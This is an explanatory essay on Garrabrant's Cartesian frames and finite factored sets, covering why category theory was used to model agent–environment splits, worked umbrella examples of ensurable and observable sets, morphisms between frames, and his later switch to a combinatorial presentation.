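# Why category theory was chosen as the language for agent–environment splits

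## What is an agent–environment split, and what is a category?

An agent–environment split divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything that responds to them. Decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) all start from such a division, and their standard models fix it before the analysis begins. In 2020, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the Cartesian frame, a mathematical object that represents one division while allowing the same world to be divided in other ways. He built the theory of these frames in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them.

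### The trouble with a fixed boundary

The clearest example of a fixed boundary is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every computable environment and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", a label that recalls Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI acts on its environment from outside, and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. The standard theory of model-free reinforcement learning, which is more practical, also treats an agent's policy as separate from the world the agent inhabits, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive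 Intelligence* (2025).

Real agents are part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts, and no screen or controller marks where she ends and the rest of the environment begins.

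The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. Suppose that two robots have had the same experiences and run the same source code. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether one of them controls both robots' actions or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a more ordinary example, a corporation. One can treat the whole corporation as a single agent, or treat its sales and finance departments as agents, or even the personal assistant and the janitor. All of these are reasonable descriptions of the same events, but a model with one built-in boundary can represent only one of them at a time.

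Emmy also has a problem choosing between actions. She will take only one, and that action is a fact about the environment like any other. If she reasons about herself well enough to be certain that she will not do A, she gives A probability zero. The expected value of doing A, computed in the usual way by conditioning on A, is then 0/0.

Cartesian frames address the boundary problem but not the problem of choice. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in the series where Garrabrant set out the theory, explicitly assumes that the agent is free to pick any of its options. The theory describes what an agent could do, and something would have to be added to it to determine what the agent will do or ought to do.

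### Cartesian frames

Let W be a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and · is a function that sends each pair (a, e) to a world a · e in W. When A and E are finite, one can write the frame as a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in each cell.

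A Cartesian frame has the same layout as the payoff table of a two-player game, but its cells hold worlds instead of payoffs, and it does not yet include utilities. In the slides for the talk *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) lists game theory among the idea's "conceptual parents", along with Hutter's agent model and Judea Pearl's theory of causality.

Nothing in the definition ties W to a single frame. Take two players, Alice and Bob, and a lamp that lights if at least one of them presses a button. Let W contain two worlds, lit and dark. Alice's frame has two rows and two columns, since Bob belongs to her environment:

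| Alice's frame | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | lit | lit |
| Alice does not press | lit | dark |

If we treat Alice and Bob as a team, the environment has only one option, so the team's frame has a single column, with a row that gives lit and a row that gives dark. Both frames are over the same W and describe the same lamp, but their agents can bring about different outcomes. The team can make the lamp dark, while Alice, whose frame puts Bob in the environment, can only ensure that it is lit.

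*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the elements of A as possible ways the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling them "actions" or "outputs". A row may stand for a single movement or for a whole policy that specifies what to do in every circumstance. The definition also doesn't include a clock, sensors or motors. Garrabrant planned to recover counterparts of inputs and outputs from the pattern of worlds in the matrix, so that less would depend on exactly where the boundary is drawn. He wanted to stop depending on questions such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words.

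### What an agent can ensure, control and observe

His main worked example is about an umbrella. The environment settles whether there is rain (r) or sun (s), and the agent either carries an umbrella (u) or does not (n). There are four worlds, ur, us, nr and ns, where ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, and so on. In the frame C1 the agent chooses without knowing the weather:

| C1 | r | s |
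|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

In C2 the agent knows the weather before it chooses. The frame has no arrow of time in which to put "before", so the knowledge shows up as extra options. The agent can now also carry the umbrella only if it rains (u↔r) or only if the sun shines (u↔s):

| C2 | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

Garrabrant does not treat u and n as the agent's real options and the two new rows as policies built from them. One could equally start from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather", and then u and n would look like the policies built from those.

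In this theory, a property of the world is a set of worlds, so "it rains" is the set {ur, nr}. A set S is **ensurable** when some agent option guarantees it whatever the environment does. Formally, there is an a in A such that a · e lies in S for every e in E, which means that a row of the matrix lies entirely inside S. A set is **preventable** when some row lies entirely outside it, and **controllable** when it is both ensurable and preventable.

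In C1 the row u makes {ur, us} ensurable and the row n makes {nr, ns} ensurable. Any larger set that contains one of these rows is also ensurable, which adds the four sets of three worlds and W, for seven sets in all. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are controllable. The set of worlds where the agent stays dry, {ur, us, ns}, is ensurable because the agent can carry the umbrella. It is not controllable because the agent cannot ensure that it gets wet, since the sun may shine.

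C2 has two more ensurable sets, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}, and both are also controllable. The agent in C2 can see the sky, so it controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, whereas the agent in C1 could match the weather only by luck.

A set S is **observable** when, for any two agent options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has the option "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". More exactly, there must be a row that agrees with a₀ wherever its own entry lies in S, and with a₁ wherever its own entry lies outside S. Rain is not observable in C1, because taking u for a₀ and n for a₁ requires the row (ur, ns), which C1 does not contain. C2 does contain it, as u↔r. Rain is observable in C2 because C2 has a row for every combination of something to do in the rain and something to do in the sun, so it contains the required row for any choice of a₀ and a₁.

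The complete lists, which Garrabrant gives in the slides, are these:

| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensurable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, the four three-world sets, W | the same, plus {ur, ns} and {nr, us} |
| Controllable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |
| Observable | the empty set, W | the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, W |

Seeing is defined as a fact about options because a frame contains nothing else to define it with. If an agent sees rain but can never make its actions depend on the rain, then its matrix is C1, and seeing the rain makes no difference to what it can bring about. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* argues that in a theory built on available choices, the nearest thing to an input is an answer to the question "What can I condition my choices on?"

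The definition is strict, though, and one missing policy is enough to violate it. If we delete the row u↔s from C2, the agent can still take an umbrella exactly when it rains, but rain is no longer observable because the agent no longer has the policy "no umbrella if it rains, otherwise umbrella".

An agent also cannot observe what it controls. For example, the agent of C2 cannot observe its own umbrella, the set {ur, us}. If it could, it would have a row for the policy "n if I have an umbrella, otherwise u". When it rains, if the outcome is ur, the agent has an umbrella, so the policy requires the outcome of n, which is nr. If the outcome is nr, the agent has no umbrella, so the policy requires ur. No row can satisfy this policy, so adding rows to C2 would not help. Garrabrant proves in general that when the environment has at least one option, no set is both controllable and observable.

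Under this definition, a bystander with a single option controls nothing and observes every set of worlds, because "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁" is trivial when a₀ and a₁ are the same option. An agent that can pick any world observes only W and the empty set. Garrabrant grants that one might have expected the bystander to observe nothing and the all-powerful agent to observe everything.

A third umbrella frame adds to C2 a column m, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every cell in the column holds the same world m. Because every row now contains m, no row can avoid a set that includes m or stay inside a set that excludes it, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the property "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". The set {m} is also observable, although the agent never exists in the world where the meteor strikes. These oddities show that "observe"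 is a technical term here and that its everyday sense is an unreliable guide, but they do not make the definition inconsistent.

### When two frames count as the same

A matrix can contain distinctions that make no difference. In the third post of the series, *Biextensional Equivalence*, Garrabrant describes an agent that chooses whether to think about green or red and, separately, whether to stay at home or go for a walk. The environment is either safe or full of bears. If the possible worlds do not record thoughts, the frame looks like this:

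| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| green, home | w₁ | w₂ |
| green, walk | w₃ | w₄ |
| red, home | w₁ | w₂ |
| red, walk | w₃ | w₄ |

The rows for green are identical to the rows for red. Merging the duplicates leaves a two-by-two matrix, with one row for staying at home and one for walking. Two frames are **biextensionally equivalent** when merging all duplicate rows and columns turns them into the same matrix, apart from the names and order of the options. The order of merging does not affect the result.

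If the worlds had recorded the agent's thoughts, the table would have contained eight different worlds, with nothing to merge. The eight-world frame is not equivalent to the four-world one, because equivalence compares frames whose cells hold the same worlds. Garrabrant values equivalence because it lets one "be less realist about possible agents and possible environments" and emphasize differences between worlds. This fits the original complaint about boundaries. If no single way of dividing up the world is the true one, the labels a particular division gives its rows and columns should not matter much either.

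### Categories, morphisms and functors

Everything up to this point needs only sets, functions and tables. Sets and functions are also the easiest way into category theory.

A function from a set X to a set Y assigns to each element of X one element of Y. Let p be the function from the four umbrella worlds to {wet, dry} that sends nr to wet and the other three worlds to dry. Let q be the function from {wet, dry} to {stay in, go out} that gives the walker's plan for the next day, sending wet to "stay in" and dry to "go out". Applying p and then q gives a function from the umbrella worlds to the next day's plans, written q ∘ p. Combining functions this way is called composition, and it obeys two rules. First, it is associative, meaning that if a third function r can be applied after q, the grouping does not matter, so r ∘ (q ∘ p) = (r ∘ q) ∘ p. Second, every set has an identity function, which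 sends each element to itself, and composing it with another function leaves that function unchanged.

A **category** consists of a collection of objects and a collection of **morphisms**, also called maps or arrows, each of which runs from one object to another. If one morphism ends where another begins, the two have a composite, which is also a morphism in the category. Every object has an identity morphism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the two axioms: composition is associative, and composing a morphism with an identity leaves it unchanged. The standard example is the category Set, whose objects are sets and whose morphisms are the functions between them.

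In many categories, the objects are sets with some extra structure and the morphisms are the functions that respect it. For example, the objects could be ordered lists and the morphisms the functions that never reverse the order of two items. But *Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics* (2019) emphasises that the objects and morphisms can be anything that satisfies the axioms. The whole numbers, for instance, form a category whose morphisms are not functions, with exactly one morphism from a to b whenever a ≤ b. Morphisms compose because a ≤ b and b ≤ c together give a ≤ c, and each number has an identity morphism because a ≤ a.

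The axioms of a category do not mention elements, so a category theorist has to express facts about an object through the arrows into and out of it. In Set, a function from a one-element set to X picks out one element of X, so arrows can represent elements. Arrows also define when two objects count as the same. Two objects are isomorphic when there are arrows in both directions that compose, in either order, to an identity. Two finite sets are isomorphic in Set exactly when they have the same number of elements.

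A **functor** is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms. Garrabrant and colleagues give the conditions in a footnote: a functor must preserve where each morphism starts and ends, preserve composition, and send identities to identities. For example, one functor from Set to itself sends each set X to the set of all its subsets, and each function f from X to Y to the function that takes a subset of X to the subset of Y that f reaches from it. With the functions p and q above, the subset {nr, ns} ("no umbrella") goes to {wet, dry} under p, and from there to {stay in, go out} under q. Applying q ∘ p in one step gives the same result. The functor preserves composition because the two results agree for every subset and every pair of composable functions. It preserves identities because the identity function on X leaves every subset of X unchanged.

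*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes that a Cartesian frame is mathematically a Chu space, a structure that mathematicians had already studied, mostly through category theory. Garrabrant gave it a new name because he was adding an interpretation about agency. For each set of worlds W, the frames over W are the objects of a category, Chu(W). A morphism from one frame to another is a pair of functions, one from the first frame's agent to the second's and one from the second frame's environment to the first's, that agree on the resulting world.

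## What reasons did the author give for using category theory, and later for leaving it out?

Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in October 2020 as the objects of a category. In May 2021 he presented their successor, finite factored sets, in the language of ordinary sets. His reasons for developing Cartesian frames are about agency and hardly involve category theory. He explicitly gave reasons for leaving category theory out of finite factored sets, mostly to do with his own way of working and his audience.

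### The aims of 2020

Garrabrant wanted to replace the cybernetic agent model, the step-by-step model on which AIXI is built. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he gives three aims: to derive inputs, outputs and time from something more basic, to allow many ways of dividing up the same world, and to represent subagents (agents that are part of other agents). Game theory also divides the world into players, but he points out that it cannot represent overlapping nontrivial agents, such as a corporation and its sales department.

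He summed up the project as "applying reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's, with a motivation like Hutter's". Pearl starts from a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values of some variables, and infers from its pattern which variables could have influenced which. The objects from game theory are payoff tables. From Hutter comes the wish for a general model of an agent acting in an environment. Garrabrant lays out the analogy in three rows:

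| | What one starts with | What one derives |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | a joint probability distribution | a causal diagram |
| Games | a normal-form game (a payoff table) | an extensive-form game (a tree showing who moves when and what each player knows) |
| Agency | a Cartesian frame | control, observation, subagents, time |

Garrabrant considers games the closest mathematical analogy. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose the only possible offers are an even split and a lopsided one. The responder sees the offer before replying, so she has four policies: accept either offer, refuse both, accept only the even split, or accept only the lopsided one. A table with a row for each policy and a column for each offer has the same shape as the umbrella frame C2. He wanted to know when someone can work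 out from the unlabeled table alone who moved first and who knew what.

Whether the responder can observe the offer depends on what the worlds record. If each world records both the offer and the reply, they can, just as the agent in C2 can observe rain. If each world records only how much money each player gets, refusing either offer leads to the same world, in which nobody gets anything, so that world appears in both columns. Garrabrant proves that a set can be observable only if every column lies entirely inside it or entirely outside it. The only observable sets are therefore the empty set and W, even though the responder still sees the offer.

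He also saw a hint of time in the result that no set is both controllable and observable. Whatever an agent observes would have to come before whatever it controls, so a matrix might contain a "before" and an "after" even though it doesn't explicitly represent time.

Garrabrant differed from Pearl on one point, which became central to his next theory. Pearl's method starts with a given list of variables, whereas Garrabrant wanted to start with a bare set of possible worlds and derive the variables, or to reason with several incompatible lists at once.

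### How category theory came in

Garrabrant stated all of these aims without category theory. He introduces the subject in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* by observing that frames "are exactly Chu spaces", and then describes what Chu spaces allow him to express. For example, two agents have a sum, which can choose any option available to either of them, and a tensor, which can accomplish anything the two could accomplish as a team. In the slides for his first talk, he likewise defines frames, works through the umbrella examples and states the theorem about control and observation before he introduces a category.

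The case for category theory lies in how the author goes on to use it. The category supplies maps between frames, a symmetry between agent and environment, and a body of existing results. Neither the opening post nor the slides contain a separate argument that a theory of agency should use category theory.

Garrabrant writes that he had found a new perspective on the work of other researchers at his institute that seemed more important to him than "the mathematical structure per se". He published the mathematical object with its interpretation to see whether the two together would convey that perspective. He also wanted collaborators, and he hoped that researchers would come to use frames as readily as they use the cybernetic model.

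He came closer to defending a categorical definition in a June 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI risk research. In the episode, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he recalls giving several definitions of a subagent, and says the one in terms of morphisms was opaque but very short. He used the definitions to support each other. The longer ones showed that the short one captured something people care about, and its simplicity suggested that the concept was natural. This is a reasonable argument for that definition but a weaker one for using category theory, because the definition is short only for someone who already has the category.

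### The version for philosophers

In their 2021 paper, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild moved most of the category theory into an appendix and worked mainly with matrices in the body. They still count morphisms among the "novel strengths" of Cartesian frames. They describe a frame on its own as a generalised decision matrix and say that morphisms take the theory a step further.

They do not explain this choice, but they probably made it for their intended readers. Garrabrant (2021) announced the paper as a version that Herrmann and Lopez-Wild had rewritten for philosophers, and philosophers who study decisions already use matrices. The paper introduces frames through Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses whether an agent will take one box or two and uses that guess to decide whether to put money in the opaque box. The agent then chooses. In the matrix, the rows are the agent's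 two choices and the columns are the two possible states of the opaque box. This matrix is already close to the definition of a Cartesian frame.

The paper also connects frames to debates these readers know. One is over Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds, the question of what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description of a decision is still the best in a more detailed one. Another is over whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Garrabrant and his co-authors suggest treating the group as an agent with its own options, so that the same standard of rationality can apply to the group and its members.

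Some category theory remains in the main text. The authors use functors to move between coarser and finer descriptions of the world, and their first definition of a subagent is categorical. The appendix contains proofs that Chu(W) is a category and that the categorical definition of a subagent agrees with a more concrete one. In their conclusion, they propose developing the categorical framework into an independent foundation for frames, to see how far it would streamline proofs and help solve philosophical problems. A year after the original posts, they still treated the language's value for philosophy as an open question.

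### From frames to finite factored sets

By then Garrabrant had already moved on. He was dissatisfied with frames for a reason unrelated to category theory. He had set out to derive what other models assume, but his own theory took the function from A × E to W as given. He told AXRP that this function felt as if it was itself derived.

Garrabrant saw two assumptions in the function from A × E to the world. Because it is a function, the agent's choice and the environment's choice together must determine the world. Because its domain is a product, the two choices must also be separate, meaning that every combination is possible and one can change the agent's choice without changing the environment's. In the lamp example, using a table with a cell for every combination of Alice's and Bob's choices means assuming that the choices are separate without explaining what makes them so. Garrabrant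 wanted to express this separateness as a condition that a structure might or might not satisfy.

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts from partitions. A partition divides a set into parts that do not overlap, and one can think of it as a question with one part for each answer. Three questions divide the set {0, 1, 2, 3} into halves:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
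| Small or large? | small | small | large | large |
| Even or odd? | even | odd | even | odd |
| Inner or outer? | outer | inner | inner | outer |

A **factorization** of a set is a collection of nontrivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one element. "Small or large?" and "even or odd?" form a factorization, because small and even gives 0, small and odd gives 1, large and even gives 2, and large and odd gives 3. Any two of the three questions work, which gives three factorizations. All three together do not work, because no number in the set is small, even and inner. The fourth and last factorization has a single factor, which puts each number in its own part. A **finite factored set** is a finite set together with one of its factorizations.

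The factors are the basic facts from which everything else follows. The **history** of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. One partition is before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Two partitions are **orthogonal** if their histories share no factors.

Suppose the factors are "small or large?" and "even or odd?". Each has only itself in its history, so they are orthogonal. "Inner or outer?" has both in its history, because settling it requires both answers, so it comes after each of them. But if we choose "small or large?" and "inner or outer?" as the factors, "even or odd?" becomes the later, derived question, so the four numbers alone do not determine which questions are basic.

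Statistical data can help determine this. The main example in the talk *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) uses two binary variables, X and Y, and a third variable, Z, that records whether they match. Suppose X is 1 30% of the time, and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 20% of the time, whatever X is. X and Y are then correlated, but Pearl's method cannot determine from these two variables alone whether X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both.

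However, Z is independent of X, because the copying errors do not depend on X. Garrabrant takes this independence as evidence that X and Z are orthogonal, so their histories share no factor. He can then infer the order:

1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or Z's. None is in Z's, so all of them are in Y's.
2. If X and Y had the same history, Z's history would lie inside it, because X and Y together determine Z. But Z's history shares nothing with X's, so it would be empty, and Z could never vary.
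3. Z does vary, so X's history is strictly smaller than Y's, and X is before Y.

The method works only if the probabilities contain no coincidences. If X were 1 exactly half the time, Z would also be independent of Y, and the same reasoning would also put Y before X. Garrabrant acknowledged on AXRP that his framework, like Pearl's, does not handle such special probabilities, and suggested adding symmetries to factored sets so that it could.

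In the talk, Garrabrant called finite factored sets the successor to Cartesian frames. He models a set of observable situations with a function from a factored set to that set, and he said that such a model with two factors is basically a Cartesian frame. For the lamp, the factored set has four elements, one for each combination of Alice's and Bob's choices. Its factors are "does Alice press?" and "does Bob press?", and the function sends three of the elements to lit and one to dark. The factorization makes explicit that the two choices are separate, which was built into the frame's notation.

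### Why he left category theory out

A listener at the talk asked whether Garrabrant had tried to define morphisms between finite factored sets and derive histories from them. Garrabrant said he had a category in mind and a way to describe history and orthogonality within it, but had chosen a "combinatorialist aesthetic" to keep the prerequisites low. His doctorate was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite things.

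He gave a fuller answer a month later on AXRP, when Filan suggested that much of the work looked as if it could be category theory. Garrabrant agreed, but said he trusted his taste in category theory less. When he worked in it, he kept changing things and did not finish, so he put that version off. He also thought that even if category theory made the theory prettier, adding prerequisites would do unusual harm here, because someone who knows what a set is can follow almost all of the proofs.

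A missing number sequence also influenced him. It counts the factorizations of a set with n elements. For n = 4 there are four, as above. For n = 6, the six elements can fill a two-by-three grid in 720 ways. The 12 ways of reordering the rows and columns all give the same factorization, so there are 720 / 12 = 60 factorizations of this kind. Adding the factorization with a single factor gives 61. The counts for n = 8, 9 and 10 are 1,681, 5,041 and 15,121.

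Mathematicians look up sequences like this in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of more than 300,000 entries, to find out whether anyone has studied them. The Bell numbers, which count partitions, are entry 110, but the numbers of factorizations were missing until Garrabrant added them on April 30, 2021. He told AXRP that he finds it hard to work out what other people have already done, and that the sequence's absence felt like a very objective test. He kept the combinatorial presentation partly because he could use this fact in an "initial sell".

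None of these reasons is an objection to describing the subject with category theory. Garrabrant told Filan that he had worked out a lot of the categorical version and expected it to be "pretty nice". He thought it would improve even conditional orthogonality, which defines when two partitions are separate given some further fact. The definition in his talk relies on a condition he admitted was hard to motivate, while the alternative he sketched on AXRP merges factors instead.

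We can illustrate merging with a factored set made of two bits, mine and yours, whose four elements form a two-by-two grid. Learning that my bit is 0 leaves one row of the grid. Because a row is a rectangle, we don't need to merge the factors, and the bits are still orthogonal. Learning instead that the bits are equal leaves a diagonal, which isn't a rectangle, so we merge the two factors into one. Both bits now depend on the same factor, so they are not orthogonal given that they are equal.

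Some categorical thinking remains in the combinatorial version. Garrabrant presents factorizations as dual to partitions, and he gets one definition from the other by replacing subsets with partitions and disjoint union with product, and by reversing the direction of a function. Reversing arrows is a standard way to produce dual concepts in category theory. During the talk, one listener asked whether a factorization was to a category what a partition was to the opposite category, in which all the arrows are reversed.

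The chat during *Finite Factored Sets* gives some support to Garrabrant's worry about prerequisites. David Manheim was glad not to need category theory. Glenn Willen was too, but he suspected that the theory would be easier to understand with category theory if he knew it. These are casual remarks by a few people, but they illustrate the trade-off Garrabrant had in mind, that the categorical version might be clearer, but only to readers who know category theory.

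Garrabrant's reasons for leaving category theory out also suggest why he used it in 2020, although he does not draw the comparison himself. Mathematicians had already settled on a definition of morphisms between Chu spaces, so he had a category as soon as he recognised frames as Chu spaces. For factored sets he had to choose the morphisms himself, so a lack of confidence in his taste would matter much more.

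### What happened to the categorical version

Garrabrant kept the combinatorial form when he published finite factored sets as a paper in September 2021, and described the paper as approximately identical to his earlier posts. Ramana Kumar had formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a logical system in which a computer can check proofs. At the time of the paper, he was doing the same for finite factored sets.

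The extension to infinite sets ran into difficulties with the definition of history. AXRP records Garrabrant's example of an infinite string of bits, with one factor for each bit, and the question "are there finitely many ones?" Any infinite tail of the string is enough to answer it, so one can ignore the first bit, or the first million. No bit belongs to all of these tails, so there is no smallest set of factors that answers the question, and its history does not exist.

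On AXRP, Garrabrant also named "converting everything to category theory" as a project for someone else, and offered to talk to anyone who wanted to try. No complete conversion seems to have appeared as of late 2026. One reader posted a partial translation in an online discussion of the theory. It defines morphisms between partitions and between factorizations and uses them to recover histories, time and orthogonality, but does not cover conditional orthogonality.

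## What do structure-preserving maps between splits add?

A Cartesian frame describes one split between agent and environment, but many of the questions behind the theory involve comparing two. For example, we might ask whether an agent that sees the sky is more capable than one that doesn't, or whether an agent's powers change when we describe the world in less detail. Garrabrant uses morphisms for the first comparison and functors for the second. The umbrella frames are small enough that we can work out both by hand and see which results depend on the category.

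### One function forward, one backward

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same set of worlds. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and every f in F. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild call the equation the adjointness condition.

The equation starts with a row a of matrix C and a column f of matrix D. To get a world, we need a row and a column of the same matrix. We can use g to map a to a row of D and look up the cell (g(a), f), or use h to map f to a column of C and look up the cell (a, h(f)). Both cells must contain the same world.

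The backward direction looks less arbitrary if we treat columns as functions. A column f of D assigns a world to each option of D's agent. If we apply g first, f also assigns a world to each option of C's agent. The condition requires C to have a column that makes these same assignments, and h(f) is that column. *Chu Are You*, an informal introduction to Chu spaces, explains this similarly, with rows as pieces and columns as the permitted ways to colour them. A map respects the rules if every permitted colouring of the target corresponds to a permitted colouring of the source. One commenter felt that the post had not motivated the backward function and offered an argument from composition instead, which is that a function from P to Q turns every function out of Q into a function out of P.

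It also helps to see what would go wrong if both functions ran forward. Recall the third umbrella frame, which adds to C2 a column m where a meteor strikes. With two forward functions, we could map C2 into the meteor frame by sending every row and column to its namesake, and nothing would make us look at column m. But the agent facing the meteor can no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, so a map in this direction would be a poor sign of strength. With h running backward, every column of the target needs a counterpart in the source. C2 has no column of m's, so no morphism runs from C2 to the meteor frame. One does run from the meteor frame to C2. (Lenses, another kind of two-way map, have a backward part that can also depend on the forward input.)

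In C1, the first of the two original umbrella frames, the agent chooses between u and n without knowing the weather. In C2, the second, it also has the options u↔r and u↔s. There is a morphism from C1 to C2 in which g sends u to u and n to n, and h sends r to r and s to s. The equation holds in all four cases because the rows of C1 are also the first two rows of C2.

No morphism runs from C2 to C1. The trouble comes from u↔r, whose row is (ur, ns). For a = u↔r, the left side of the equation is always a cell of this row, so it is ur or ns whatever h does. The right side is a cell in the row of g(u↔r), and g has only two rows to choose from:

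- If g(u↔r) = u, the column s gives us, which is not in the row (ur, ns).
- If g(u↔r) = n, the column r gives nr, which is not in the row either.

The same reasoning gives a quick test for any pair of frames. The row of g(a) can contain only worlds that appear in the row of a.

### An interface and a comparison of strength

In the slides for his first talk, Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface that lets C's agent interact with D's environment. He also interprets the existence of such a morphism as meaning that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

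*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post in the series, makes the first reading precise by constructing a frame M between C and D. M has C's agent and D's environment, and its cell for a and f holds the world that both sides of the equation give. Garrabrant describes C's agent as playing D's game while still thinking that it is playing its own. He adds that two large random frames usually have no morphism between them, so it is significant when a pair of frames has such an interface.

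The second reading also follows from M. The morphism from C to D is the composite of a morphism from C to M, which changes only the columns, and one from M to D, which changes only the rows. The first step may delete columns of C, and the second may add rows. Either step may also create or merge duplicates, which make no difference to the agent's choices. So, duplicates aside, we get from C to D by giving the environment fewer possibilities and the agent more. Garrabrant compares the morphism to strategy-stealing, since it gives D's agent a way to do anything that C's agent can do.

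His example is a student deciding whether to study for a test. If she doesn't study, she gets a C+. If she does, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Yesterday she could also have copied another student's answers for a guaranteed A+, but she decided not to cheat. Yesterday's frame is today's with an extra row for cheating, so a morphism runs from today's frame to yesterday's. If she then learns that the teacher is demanding, her new frame is today's without the typical teacher's column, and a morphism runs from today's frame to the new one. No morphism runs in either direction between yesterday's frame and the new one, so the comparison leaves some agents unranked.

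The example also shows that a "stronger" agent is not necessarily better off, since the column that disappears is the one with the more generous teacher. Garrabrant notes that an agent facing fewer environments is guaranteed to be better off in a zero-sum game, but not in general, because some of the lost environments might have been good for it.

The number of options an agent has does not show how strong it is. In the comments on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post, a reader tried to list every frame with a morphism into a simple two-by-two frame. A reply pointed out that there are infinitely many, even without duplicate rows or columns. One can copy a row of the two-by-two frame any number of times, then add columns in which the copies differ. The resulting agent may have a hundred distinct options, but because of the extra columns, it can ensure no more than the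 agent with two.

### Ensuring something, as a map

A set of worlds S is ensurable in a frame C if some row of C lies entirely inside S. According to the fourth post, this holds exactly when there is a morphism from 1_S to C. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a reference list for the series, defines 1_S as the frame with one agent option and one column for each world in S, containing that world. Its agent has no choice to make but is promised that the world will be in S.

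In a morphism from 1_S to C, g picks out a single option a of C's agent, because the bystander has only one option. The backward function h sends each column e of C to a column of 1_S, which is a world in S. By the equation, h(e) must be the world a · e, so a gives a morphism exactly when a · e is in S for every e. The morphisms from 1_S to C therefore correspond one to one with the rows of C that lie inside S.

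For example, let S be the set of worlds where the agent stays dry, {ur, us, ns}. 1_S has exactly one morphism to C1, which picks out the row u and sends r to ur and s to us. The row n gives no morphism because h would have to send r to nr, which is not in S. 1_S has two morphisms to C2, one for the row u and one for the row u↔r.

We can prove that stronger agents can ensure everything weaker ones can by composing morphisms, without referring to rows or worlds. If S is ensurable in C, there is a morphism from 1_S to C. If there is also a morphism from C to D, the composite runs from 1_S to D, so S is ensurable in D.

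Category theory saves no work for this one result, since the proof from the matrix is just as short. If the row of a lies inside S, then for every column f of D, g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f), which is in S, so the row of g(a) lies inside S too. The categorical proof also relies on the fact that two morphisms compose, and checking this takes two uses of the same equation. If (g, h) runs from C to D and (g′, h′) runs from D to a third frame, then a combined with h(h′(x)) gives the same world as g(a) combined with h′(x), which gives the same world as g′(g(a)) combined with x.

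Describing ensurability with morphisms starts to be useful when we combine frames. The product of two frames describes an agent that prepares an option for each frame, while the environment determines which frame applies. C2 is the product of a frame for rain, with the worlds ur and nr, and a frame for sun, with the worlds us and ns. In any category, a morphism into a product is equivalent to a pair of morphisms, one into each factor. A set is therefore ensurable in the product exactly when it is ensurable in both factors. The ensurable sets in the rain frame are those that contain ur or nr, and in the sun frame, those that contain us or ns. Nine sets of worlds meet both conditions, and they are the nine ensurable sets of C2.

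However, arguments of this kind can also hide mistakes. Garrabrant's sum describes an agent that can choose which of two agents to be, and with one degenerate exception it can ensure exactly what at least one of them can. He originally claimed the same for controllable sets, which an agent can both ensure and prevent. A commenter found a counterexample with two worlds, x and y:

| First frame | | |
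|---|---|---|
| option 1 | y | x |
| option 2 | x | x |

| Second frame | | |
|---|---|---|
| option 1 | x | y |
| option 2 | y | y |

The first agent can ensure x but not prevent it, and the second can prevent x but not ensure it, so neither controls {x}. Their sum, an agent that can choose between the two roles, does control {x}, because it can ensure x with an option from the first and prevent x with an option from the second. Garrabrant deleted the claim and remarked, "This is the danger of 'Trivial' proofs." The category guarantees half of the claim, that the sum controls whatever either agent controls. To check the other half, that the sum controls nothing else, one has to look at the rows.

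### What morphisms keep track of

Garrabrant points out that a morphism says more than that one agent can ensure everything another can. We can see the difference by changing C1 so that the weather responds to the umbrella:

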